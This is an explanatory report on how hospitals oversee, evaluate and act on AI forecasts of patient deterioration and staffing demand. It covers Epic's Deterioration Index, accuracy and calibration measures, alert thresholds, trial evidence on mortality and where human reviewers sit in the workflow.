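# Oversight, monitoring and updating of AI forecasting tools that inform hospital escalation decisions

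## What do these tools forecast, and what happens when they trigger an escalation?

Hospitals use forecasting software to allocate staff and beds before the need is obvious. Some tools estimate the chance that an individual inpatient will deteriorate in the coming hours. Others estimate demand across the hospital, such as tomorrow's emergency admissions or the number of nurses a shift will need.

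Both kinds of forecast can lead to "escalation", but the word has two meanings. Patient escalation means calling more senior or more intensive care to one person, such as a transfer to intensive care or a visit from a rapid response team (critical care staff who go to deteriorating patients outside intensive care). Operational escalation means raising the hospital's level of response to pressure by opening beds, calling in staff or postponing planned work. England grades that pressure on a national scale.

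Any of these forecasts can be wrong, and an accurate tool can become less accurate as patients, staff and record systems change. Oversight means checking forecasts before people act on them, noticing when accuracy falls and controlling who may change the model. How hard this is depends a good deal on how the forecasts reach those people.

### One patient, from the record to the bedside

The most widely available deterioration score is the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the US company Epic Systems' electronic health record software. Hundreds of hospitals use the index. It gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for higher risk, and recalculates it every 15 minutes.

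The inputs are data that staff already record. Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021) lists age, recent vital signs and laboratory results, use of supplemental oxygen, the Glasgow Coma Scale (a standard measure of consciousness) and the clinician's neurological assessment. Houston Methodist counts 16 inputs and another health system, Asante, counts 17, while Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, count 31 at Stanford Hospital. The gap may come from different versions of the model or from different ways of counting. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Epic has not published its development study in a peer-reviewed journal, as Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*.

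The model is an ordinal logistic regression, a fairly old and simple technique. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products into a total z, and converts that total into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). "Ordinal" means that the outcomes have an order, here from no event through escalation of care to death. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic trained the model to predict an intensive care transfer or a call to a rapid response or resuscitation team within 12 hours, or death within 38 hours. Because escalation and death differ in severity, Epic lets each hospital set two alert thresholds, one for medium risk and one for high risk.

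Each hospital decides what happens after the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a nurse on a general medical ward at Stanford records a faster breathing rate and starts the patient on oxygen. The next run of the model uses those values, and the score reaches 65, the single threshold Stanford chose. The software then puts a flag beside the patient's name on the ward list and sends an alert to the phones of the assigned nurse and the resident doctors. Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023), a case study that the hospital wrote for an industry award, describes the next steps. The nurse and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, assess the patient and judge whether the alert is valid. Within two hours, nurses and doctors hold a short "huddle", in person or by phone, and work through a checklist of possible causes and responses.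 No particular action is compulsory, and the result can be a transfer to intensive care, a rapid response call, new treatment or no change.

Stanford set the threshold using a local test on 6,232 past stays. It counted a prediction as correct only if the patient deteriorated 6 to 18 hours later, since a shorter warning would leave too little time to prevent it. By that standard, about one in five flagged patients deteriorated, and the tool flagged only about 20% of all patients who deteriorated. Most clinicians in a focus group still wanted the alert, on the understanding that it would not replace their existing screening.

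Over the first year and a half of use, the model flagged 601 of 6,392 stays (9.4%) at least once, and staff documented the agreed workflow about 70% of the time. In a survey of 19 residents, half took no action of their own in response to an alert, and 30% of the physicians said they had often just seen the patient, which made further action feel redundant. Stanford's team acknowledged that the alerts often gave doctors no new information. They thought the model's value lay in getting nurses and doctors to act together on a patient one of them was already worried about. This is the project team's own judgement, but if it is right, hospitals need to monitor more than the accuracy of the score.

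Other hospitals route the alert differently. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* describes 11 hospitals where alerts for the highest-risk category go straight to the rapid response team. *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration* (Tran, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol at The Ottawa Hospital for a different score, which takes in data from a bedside monitor every minute. The response team's nurse first phones or visits the ward and checks the equipment if the reading looks wrong. A formal call follows only if a team member thinks the patient warrants it.

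### Forecasting demand on the hospital

A demand forecast usually informs a decision about staff or beds, which someone has to make well before the outcome is known. There is no individual patient whom a nurse can examine to check the forecast.

Hu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, tested a two-stage forecast in an emergency department with about 245 patients a day. The hospital sets its basic nursing roster four to six weeks ahead, so the first forecast uses little more than the day of the week and the time of day. A second forecast, made one day before the shift, adds newer information such as the number of patients in the department and the weather. If the second forecast is higher, nurse leaders learn how many extra nurses to call in, at a higher rate of pay. The second forecast was slightly more accurate,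 with an average error of 12.1%, compared with 13.4% for the first.

Acting on the forecast was the bigger obstacle. For day shifts, leaders reported following the suggestion 17.4% of the time and being unable to find enough nurses 40.6% of the time. This is why warning time matters. In *Stakeholder perspectives and requirements for environmental-data-driven capacity forecasting in stroke care*, a survey of German stroke units, staff wanted 24 to 48 hours' notice and said that a forecast of three or four extra beds would be enough to start preparations. They were evenly split on whether they needed such a system.

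The two families of tool can also share a model. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a London teaching hospital that estimated each emergency patient's probability of admission and combined the results into a forecast of beds needed. If ten patients each have a 30% chance of admission, the expected number of admissions is three. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is √(10 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 1.4, so anything from one to five admissions would be unremarkable. Random errors in the individual estimates partly cancel when summed, but a consistent error does not. With 40 patients in the department, a model that overstates every patient's chance by five percentage points will overstate the expected number of beds needed by two.

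### What changes when the forecast is part of the workflow

A hospital can display a forecast without attaching any process to it, so staff see it only if they look. At Houston Methodist, doctors could add the Deterioration Index as a column in their patient lists. *EmergInsight* describes a dashboard that displays predicted emergency visits for managers to consult.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) uses "embedding" to mean fixing who sees a prediction, when, through which interface and with what options for action. The paper found predictions delivered through passive displays, pop-ups that block the screen until someone responds, ranked worklists, links to a ready-made set of orders, and messages to a named team. Passive displays don't interrupt staff, but they are easy to miss.

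Embedding these tools in hospital workflows changes which patients staff see first. In Stanford's survey of nurses, charge nurses reported changing patient assignments when a patient was flagged, and bedside nurses reported visiting flagged patients more often or examining them more thoroughly. The hospital wanted these changes, but nursing time is limited, so an extra round for one patient may take time from another.

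Staff also come to rely on the tool, including when it gives no alert. Edelson and colleagues warn that a score that misses deterioration may give staff a false sense of security. At Stanford's threshold, the tool missed about four deteriorations in five, so the absence of an alert was weak evidence that a patient was safe, but a busy doctor would see no reminder of this on the ward list.

*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that staff often enter the data behind these scores late or inconsistently. For example, a nurse might measure a worrying breathing rate at noon but not enter it until two o'clock. The model would run eight times on the old value, the score would stay below the threshold, no phone would ring, and the doctor would go to see someone else, even though the software had worked as designed. The harm would arise because nobody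 had a reason to look, whereas a wrong number on a dashboard does harm only if somebody sees it and believes it. With a staffing forecast, the equivalent fault is a short-staffed shift, and by the time it shows there may be no nurses left to call.

### Measuring accuracy over 1,000 hospital stays

The basic measures of accuracy are easiest to see with counts. Take 1,000 hospital stays in which 40 patients deteriorate and 960 do not.

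- **Sensitivity** is the share of deteriorating patients whom the tool flagged beforehand. At 60%, it flags 24 of the 40 and misses 16.
- **Specificity** is the share of the other patients whom it correctly leaves alone. At 90%, it leaves 864 of the 960 alone and raises 96 false alarms.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who go on to deteriorate. The tool flags 24 + 96 = 120 patients, and 24 / 120 is 20%. Staff assess five patients for each one who deteriorates.

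Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common deterioration is. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, a tool with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 60 of them along with 90 others, for a positive predictive value of 40%. If only 10 of the 1,000 deteriorate, the value falls to about 6%. A figure from one hospital may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

Discrimination is the ability to rank patients correctly. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of the Deterioration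 Index covering 542,983 stays and found an AUROC of 0.79. Individual results ranged from 0.63, in a small group of Covid-19 patients, to 0.85.

A tool is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the tool gave each of the 120 flagged patients a 35% risk, it would be predicting 42 deteriorations when only 24 occurred. It could still rank patients by risk very well, and so have an excellent AUROC. Byrd and colleagues ran the Deterioration Index at eight hospitals with the scores hidden from staff and found that it consistently overestimated risk. Stanford's alert gives the risk as "greater than 20%" instead of presenting the raw score of 65 as a probability. That wording probably still overstates the risk for a patient who has only just crossed the threshold, because 20% was the average for everyone at or above it.

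Reported performance also depends on whether evaluators count stays or individual scores. The 1,000-stay example counts each stay once, but the index produces a new score every 15 minutes. Byrd and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.685 when they used the highest score from each stay, and 0.759 when they used every score and checked whether an event followed within 12 hours. Epic's own reported AUROC fell from 0.801 to 0.710 when it switched from counting stays to counting individual scores in late 2022. A difference this large between two reports on the same tool can therefore reflect the counting method rather than a change in the tool's performance.

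### Moving the threshold

Moving the alert threshold lets a hospital choose whether to have more missed cases or more false alerts, but it does not make the model more accurate. The middle row of the table below repeats the example above, and the other rows use invented but plausible figures for the same 1,000 stays.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients flagged | Deteriorations missed | Positive predictive value |
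|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 40% | 97.5% | 40 | 24 | 40% |
| Middle | 60% | 90% | 120 | 16 | 20% |
| Lower | 80% | 75% | 272 | 8 | 12% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the lower one identifies eight more deteriorating patients and adds 152 assessments, or 19 for each additional patient identified.

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores over 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses, where about 46 stays in 1,000 ended in deterioration on the ward. One of the scores, the Deterioration Index, would have flagged 335 patients per 1,000 stays at a threshold of 41 and found 38 of the 46 deteriorations. At a threshold of 54, it would have flagged 105 and found 25. The lower threshold therefore produces about 18 extra flags for each extra deterioration found.

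The same study reports a median warning time of 31 hours at the threshold of 41 and one hour at 54. The researchers counted every deterioration that never reached the threshold as zero hours of warning. At 54, these made up 46% of deteriorations, so the one-hour median mostly reflects missed patients rather than late alerts.

The index also ranked patients slightly less well (0.808) than the National Early Warning Score (0.829), a points system that staff can add up by hand. eCART performed best, at 0.895. Two of the study's authors hold a patent on eCART, so it would be useful for others to repeat the comparison, but the patent does not obviously explain why a simple points system beat Epic's model.

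Extra flags take up staff time, and staff may also start to ignore them. Amusa and colleagues report that when two Duke University hospitals used the National Early Warning Score to trigger automatic alerts, the system issued more than 175,000 alerts, some patients set off over 100 in a day, and nurses ignored 86% of them.

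## Do patients do better when a forecast triggers the response?

A forecast helps a patient only if someone sees it, reaches the bedside in time and has a treatment that works. The ignored alerts at Duke show how easily one of these steps can fail. Researchers therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a tool saves lives. They have to compare patients whose forecasts reached staff with similar patients whose forecasts did not.

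### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

Nahass, Hanna and colleagues made such a comparison for the Epic Deterioration Index, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. They studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals. In the first period, the software calculated the scores but staff did not use them. In the second, a score above 60 triggered a message directly to the rapid response team's phones.

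The health system spent about a year adjusting the alert before using it everywhere. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in February 2023 a committee at the flagship hospital began checking how often the alerts fired and for which patients, and found them oversensitive. A pilot started there in May, followed by three more hospitals with differently staffed response teams, and all the system's hospitals were using the alert by March 2024. The committee chose to alert the response team instead of the bedside nurse to spare ward staff extra work and avoid delay.

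Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. Without the six-hour rule, a score that updates every 15 minutes could trigger 24 messages in six hours about a patient the team has just seen.

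RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced that deaths in hospital among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After the researchers adjusted for differences in risk between the two groups, the odds ratio for death was 0.82. Rapid response teams saw patients in 37.5% of these stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The 18% in the headlines is the fall in the odds of death, which corresponds to a fall of about 14% in the risk. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 23.1% risk of death means odds of 0.231 / 0.769, or 0.300. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.82 gives 0.246, which converts back to a risk of 19.8%. On this rough conversion, the adjusted result is 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, compared with 4.5 in the raw figures, so measured differences between the two groups would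 explain about a quarter of the raw improvement.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) reports only an association, which is all its design can support, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" the benefit of the alerts. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes between the two periods, including changes in staffing, the mix of patients and the season's viruses. RWJBarnabas was also still installing Epic's record system, and Becker's expected the installation to finish in October 2024. Hospitals that have recently changed their record system may improve for a while because staff are getting used to the new one.

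One strength of the design is that the software was already calculating scores in the first period, so the researchers could identify the patients who would have triggered a message. Many before-and-after studies have no such group and must compare flagged patients with all patients.

Even so, patients who reach the same score can be less ill, on average, in the second period than in the first. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients pass 60 in the first period and 231 (23.1%) die. Staff then learn about the tool and record vital signs more often, so 200 less seriously ill patients also pass 60 at some point, and 10 of them die. Mortality among "high-risk" patients falls to 241 in 1,200, or 20.1%, although no lives have been saved. Risk adjustment should remove part of this effect, but only to the extent that it captures how ill the extra patients were.

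A comparison group can help with both problems. Nahass and colleagues looked at patients whose scores stayed just below the threshold, for whom the response team received no message. If deaths fell as much in that group, a general improvement in care would be the more likely explanation, but a fall only above the threshold would make the case for the alerts much stronger. Neither RWJBarnabas's announcement nor Pennic's article reports the result for this group, although it affects how much of the 18% can be attributed to the alerts. These patients may also have benefited from the program, since the hospitals had a "yellow" category for scores from 31 to 59 and trained all their staff.

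Team visits rose by 12.2 per 100 high-risk stays, and deaths fell by 3.3 per 100 on the adjusted estimate. If the extra visits produced the whole benefit, the risk of death among the newly visited patients would have had to fall by about 27 percentage points, which is more than the average initial risk in the whole group. That could happen if the newly visited patients were much sicker than average. It seems more likely that some of the benefit came from something other than the extra visits, perhaps from teams arriving earlier to see patients they would have visited anyway, or from changes unrelated to the tool.

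The researchers also lean towards a combined explanation, crediting staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams together. The senior author attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm". The health system had already committed itself publicly by then. In 2024 its chief medical officer, a co-author of the paper, told Becker's that he could not see the hospitals ever going back. The system then estimated that about 100 lives had been saved, based on figures that had not yet been peer reviewed.

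### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

Stanford's evaluation of the same index avoids most of the calendar problem. Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design on four general medicine units between January 2021 and November 2022. A patient whose score peaks at 64 should be much like one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second sets off the alert. Without the alert, outcomes should change smoothly as the score rises, so a jump at 65 is probably due to the alert and the huddle that follows it.

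The researchers found such a jump. Exposure to the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The study included 9,938 patients, but those far from the threshold contribute little to this kind of estimate, so it is less precise than would be expected from a sample of that size. It also applies only to patients of borderline risk at one hospital.

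The choice of outcome is a bigger difficulty. Success meant fewer rapid response calls at Stanford and more at RWJBarnabas. Both definitions make sense locally, because Stanford's workflow was meant to deal with problems on the ward before anyone needed the team, whereas RWJBarnabas wanted the team to come sooner. But a huddle can reduce calls just by giving nurses someone else to talk to, without necessarily helping the patient. A hospital that monitors its call rate has to decide beforehand whether it wants more calls or fewer.

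### The randomised trials

Random assignment keeps changes over time from biasing the comparison and, given enough units, evens out most other differences between the groups. The most direct evidence comes from the CONCERN trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. Its model scores risk from the way nurses record vital signs rather than from the vital signs themselves. UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* gives examples: taking readings more often than usual, taking them in the middle of the night when staff try to let patients sleep, or giving more medicines that are prescribed "as needed". Nurses do these things when they are worried, often before the vital signs look bad. The patient's record then shows the whole team whether the risk is low, increased or high, without interrupting their work, and they can click on the rating for details.

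The researchers randomised hospital units, so everyone on a unit got the same treatment. According to the trial record on Syfrah, the model also ran on the control units in silent mode, processing live data without notifying clinicians. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, across 74 units in two health systems, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% on units where clinicians saw the score and 0.95% on those where they did not, a difference of four deaths per 1,000 patients. Patients on the intervention units also had shorter stays. However, unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, whereas they stayed flat at RWJBarnabas. Staff may have moved patients earlier, but the increase also means more work for intensive care.

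The 0.55% and 0.95% figures cover all eligible patients on the units, not just those with a high score, so a change in who gets flagged cannot produce the difference between them. This is an advantage over the New Jersey figures.

The trial's main weakness is that it had only 74 units. It included 60,893 stays, but patients on the same unit share nurses, doctors and care routines, so their outcomes are not independent. The design effect adjusts for this. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the average number of patients per unit (here about 823) and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike patients on one unit are. An illustrative ICC of 0.001 gives a design effect of 1.8, which means the trial provides about as much information as 33,000 independent patients would. Only about 450 patients died, so a few unusually good or bad units can affect the result a lot. The trial also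 excluded patients in comfort care and those with orders against resuscitation or intubation, so it provides little evidence about them.

The SCREEN trial, which *JAMA* published in 2024, tested a much simpler sepsis alert that used no machine learning. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.) The alert fired when a patient met two of three conditions: low blood pressure, fast breathing and altered consciousness. Arabi and colleagues switched it on ward by ward, in random order, across 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals with 60,055 patients. Until a ward's turn came, the software recorded the alerts without showing them. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts on (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

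In this stepped-wedge design, every ward starts without the alert and ends with it, so most of the alert data come from late in the trial. The analysis must therefore separate the effect of the alert from the effect of time. That was difficult in this trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021, because Covid-19 was changing both the patients and their care from month to month. The adjustment for time may still have worked well.

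A third randomised trial used a one-off test instead of a running score. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a model that estimated the risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor if the risk was high. Among 15,965 patients treated by 39 physicians, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The warning did not come with a new team or a fixed protocol, so the result is some evidence that information alone can change care. However, a model that reads a single electrocardiogram differs from a running score, which needs someone to keep answering its alerts through the night.

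### Earlier studies without randomisation

Two older results appear in almost every argument about these tools. One is from a five-hospital study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis tool, reported in 2022 by researchers including a group at Johns Hopkins University. Libnanews' *At the hospital, an AI alert is not enough to detect sepsis* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

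All the patients in this comparison had an alert, but staff responded to some faster than others. Staff may respond faster on well-run wards, on quiet shifts or to patients whose illness is easy to recognise, and these patients might have done better anyway.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (January 2026) has a more severe version of the same weakness. The researchers followed 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert. They put the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours in the "guided" group and called the rest usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second, or about 15 patients and 31. But a patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert may not be reassessed in time, and would then be counted as usual care. If that happened to 10 of the 31, leaving them out would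 lower the usual-care rate to 1.41% and remove about two-thirds of the difference. The real number could be lower or higher, but with so few arrests, a small number of such patients could account for much of the difference.

The other well-known result comes from CHARTWatch, a machine-learning system that alerts the general medicine team at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Verma and colleagues reported in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2024 that deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% of admissions before the system was introduced to 1.6% afterward. The adjusted relative risk was 0.74 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00), so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in risk to no reduction. The study covered one unit in one hospital, and the system was in use during the pandemic. Deaths fell much less on other medical wards that did not use CHARTWatch,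 which strengthens the case that the system helped, although the difference between the two trends was not statistically clear.

Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a better comparison, though again without randomisation. In a study of 2,740 patients in New York, some units received the model's alerts, while on others the software generated alerts but withheld them. Patients on the units without alerts still got a rapid response visit if they met the standard criteria. Patients on the units that received alerts were more likely to get drugs to support the heart and circulation and less likely to die within 30 days. Both sets of units were studied at the same time, so changes in care over time should not explain the result, but differences between the units could still explain part of it.

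### The case against

The best-known failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes from the same company as the Deterioration Index. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Libnanews reports that it missed 67% of sepsis cases at the threshold they used and raised an alert on 18% of all stays. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so in every 1,000 stays, the model would have flagged 180 and found about 23 of the 70 with sepsis, which means roughly one flag in eight was correct.

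This study tested accuracy on past data, so it does not show what would have happened to patients if staff had acted on the alerts. It does limit how much good the alerts could have done, because they could not have helped patients the model missed. Epic later rebuilt the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before use. Neither the 2021 figures nor Epic's assurances about the old version should be assumed to apply to the new one.

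Other studies suggest that adding alerts can increase activity without reducing deaths. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* followed the surgical wards of a university hospital through three periods. When the hospital introduced a rapid response system, deaths fell from 15.1 to 12.9 per 1,000 admissions. When it then added automatic alerts, calls to the team nearly doubled, from 14.4 to 26.3 per 1,000, and the team saw sicker patients, but overall mortality and the rate of cardiac arrests stayed about the same. The alert period lasted only 13 months, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, it suggests that the rise in visits at RWJBarnabas is not in itself evidence of a benefit.

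A further objection is that, to justify its cost, a complicated model has to beat the simple points systems that hospitals have used for decades. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, reports on a Danish study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that covers 2,080,765 hospital stays at 15 hospitals from 2018 to 2023. The researchers compared the National Early Warning Score with a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results and medical history, measuring how many of the patients who died within 24 hours each would correctly identify.

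Over the whole population, the model added at most 1.9 identifications per 10,000 patients. Even if that rate applied to all two million stays, it would add about 400 identifications over six years, or four to five per hospital per year. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients who scored 0 to 4 on the conventional system and 78.1 per 10,000 among those who scored 7 or more.

Yesil concludes that hospitals should keep complex models for high-risk patients and use simpler scoring elsewhere. The first half doesn't quite follow. Few low-risk patients die within 24 hours, so even a very good model could find only a few more of them, and its gain per 10,000 would look small. In hospitals that follow the standard protocol, a conventional score of 7 already calls for an emergency response. Finding more high-risk patients therefore matters only if it changes what the team does, for example by helping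 a stretched team decide whom to see first. The study is also retrospective and concerns death within a day, which is late for prevention. A model that raised the alarm two days earlier could do more good, but this comparison would not detect that benefit.

Leaving blood pressure and temperature out of the conventional score reduced identifications by only 0.1 per 10,000 among low-risk patients, but by 60.2 per 10,000 among high-risk patients. Nurses might therefore safely record fewer vital signs on wards with low-risk patients.

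Machine learning did better in the comparison of six scores by Edelson and colleagues. The study used a broader outcome, which Inside Precision Medicine describes as death or transfer from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours. eCART, the only one of the six built with machine learning, performed best. The Rothman Index, a more elaborate statistical score, did no better than the conventional one, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.829. Together, the two studies suggest that a good model can improve prediction, but that the gain depends on the outcome and the patients, and that a more complex model is not always better.

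### How much of the benefit belongs to the model?

Studies differ in what they held constant, and this decides what their results can be about.

| Study | Comparison | What a difference could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Nahass and colleagues | Same score, unused, in an earlier period | Messages, training and anything else that changed |
| Gallo and colleagues | Same score, just under the threshold | The alert and the huddle |
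| CONCERN | Same score, hidden, on other units | Showing staff the score |
| SCREEN | Same rule, hidden, on wards still waiting | Showing staff the alert |
| Surgical wards | Response team without automatic alerts | The added alerts, or the passage of time |
| Danish study | Same patients, conventional score | The model alone, with no response |

None of these studies compared deaths between groups of patients who received the same response but were assessed by different models, so we cannot tell from them how many lives a better model would save. Indirect evidence suggests that the response matters more than the model. SCREEN lowered mortality with a three-part rule that a nurse could work out in her head, and CONCERN did so with a model that largely reflects what nurses have already noticed. Use of the Deterioration Index was associated with fewer deaths in New Jersey, although it ranks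 patients no better than a simple points system does.

*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (2017) tested automatic notifications based on a conventional early warning score. Among patients who set off a notification, mortality was 22.0% before the system went live and 17.3% after, almost the same fall as at RWJBarnabas nine years later. With only 669 such patients, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122). Staff did change their treatment, with the share of notifications that led to antibiotics rising from 47% to 61%. But the patients also differed between the two periods. Among those with an order against resuscitation, the share who already had it before their first notification was 35% in the control period and 52% after the system went live.

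The benefit cannot be credited to the response teams alone. ILCOR, the international body that reviews evidence on resuscitation, describes uncertainty about whether rapid response systems improve patients' outcomes at all. Part of the benefit may come from the model directing teams to the right patients. In some programmes, staff also screen alerts before they reach the team, as remote nurses do at Kaiser Permanente.

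A hospital needs to measure both the model's sensitivity and how often staff respond to its alerts. In the earlier example of 1,000 stays with 40 deteriorations and a sensitivity of 60%, if staff carry out the agreed response for 70% of flagged patients, as at Stanford, about 17 deteriorating patients get a response because of the tool (40 × 0.6 × 0.7). Raising sensitivity to 70% increases that to nearly 20, as does raising the response rate to 82%. If staff shortages or too many false alerts reduce the response rate to 50%, the number falls to 12. A dashboard that tracked only the model would not show this drop, because sensitivity would still be 60%.

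Monitoring therefore has to cover what happens to patients as well as how accurate the score is. Libnanews recommends that hospitals measure the time from alert to assessment, the number of alerts, the cases missed and the resulting changes in treatment. The studies above suggest three additions. Deaths among all ward patients are a safer measure than deaths among flagged patients, since the flagged group can change without anyone's health changing. Patients just below the threshold can serve as a permanent comparison group at almost no cost. If the alert goes to a phone, someone should check regularly that a member of the response team is carrying it. Hospitals should also keep monitoring accuracy, even though successful treatment distorts the measurement by preventing events that the model predicted.

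## Who checks a forecast before staff act, and what can the check catch?

Most deterioration alerts are false alarms, about four in five at Stanford's threshold, so someone has to decide which ones to believe. In human review, a person with the authority to reject a forecast assesses it before or while staff act on it. Hospitals differ mainly in where they put this reviewer, which affects how much the reviewer knows about the patient, how long the patient waits and whether anyone can check the decision later.

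### Four places to put the reviewer

In the shortest route, no one reviews an alert before it reaches the response team. At RWJBarnabas, the software messages the team's phones, so a team member is the first person who can reject an alert. That person can examine the patient, which provides better evidence than any chart, but false alarms take up critical care staff's time.

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, sends alerts from its Advance Alert Monitor first to an off-site team of specially trained nurses. It does this for all 21 of its hospitals in Northern California (Kaiser Permanente, 2022). One of the nurses reviews the patient's condition in depth and then contacts the response team's nurse at the hospital. The response nurse works with the doctor, the ward nurse and sometimes a social worker or palliative care specialist to adjust the care plan, and checks that it fits what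 the patient wants.

The model aims to give 12 hours' warning, which leaves time for these steps. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson and colleagues, 2020) reports that Kaiser removed the scores from ward staff's dashboards when it expanded the programme from two pilot hospitals to 19 more. This spares ward staff most of the false alarms. It may also prevent low scores from falsely reassuring doctors.

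Kaiser Permanente says that the programme has reduced deaths, and cites a 2020 evaluation by Escobar and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The programme started at different times in 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019, so the researchers could compare patients who reached the alert threshold where it was running with patients who would have reached it where it had not yet started. Of 548,838 hospital stays, 43,949 (8%) reached the threshold. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

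The hospitals did not start the programme in random order, and the comparison patients came on average from earlier months, so a general improvement in care could explain part of the difference. The study also cannot isolate the effect of the remote nurses, because every hospital in the programme had them along with the model and a reorganised response. Their review may therefore have helped or hindered the programme.

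St. Luke's, a network of 16 campuses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, sends alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index in two ways, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests*. A score above 60 alerts a nurse at a remote centre who watches three screens covering all patients. If a patient seems to be deteriorating quickly, the software can also alert the care team or the response team directly. One nurse told the newspaper that she had just noticed a patient's raised heart rate and had not yet opened the chart when a critical care doctor rushed in. A drop in the patient's oxygen level had set off the alert.

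St. Luke's reports 34% fewer cardiac arrests and 12% fewer emergency transfers to intensive care between 2022 and 2024. These are the network's own figures, with no comparison group. Arrests can also fall because more patients have do-not-resuscitate orders. The figures do not separate alerts that a nurse screened from those that went straight to a team.

At Duke University Hospital, a rapid response nurse uses the Sepsis Watch dashboard to monitor emergency department patients, reads the chart of anyone at high risk and phones the treating doctor, who makes the final decision on whether to treat for sepsis. The nurse then tracks whether staff complete the treatment steps on time. Sendak and colleagues described this process in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020). The process relies on the nurse's tact. In *Repairing Innovation*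 (2020), Elish and Watkins found that the nurses had to work out for themselves when to call and how to present a computer's warning to a doctor who had not asked for it.

The fourth arrangement alerts the people already caring for the patient. Stanford chose this approach, and its study protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, explains why both the nurse and the doctor get the alert. Nurses spend most of the day on one unit, while doctors move between units, with an average of 12 patients per team, and read the record on their phones. So the nurse can usually look at the patient sooner.

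*Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes two features that make the alert easier to check. The software interrupts doctors by phone only when it has newly flagged a patient within the past 24 hours. The record also shows how much each input contributed to the score, so a nurse surprised by the score can look for a wrong or outdated reading. Stanford asks the nurse and doctor to hold their huddle even if they disagree with the prediction, so that they talk before rejecting an alert.

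Nurses and doctors record their discussion on a shared checklist. Stanford set a target of only 50% completion, because most flagged patients would never deteriorate and staff would rightly skip the full process for some of them. Nurses contributed to every completed checklist, but doctors rarely documented their part. In the survey of residents, 64% said the nurse had contacted them after an alert, so the checklist probably understates how often the two talked.

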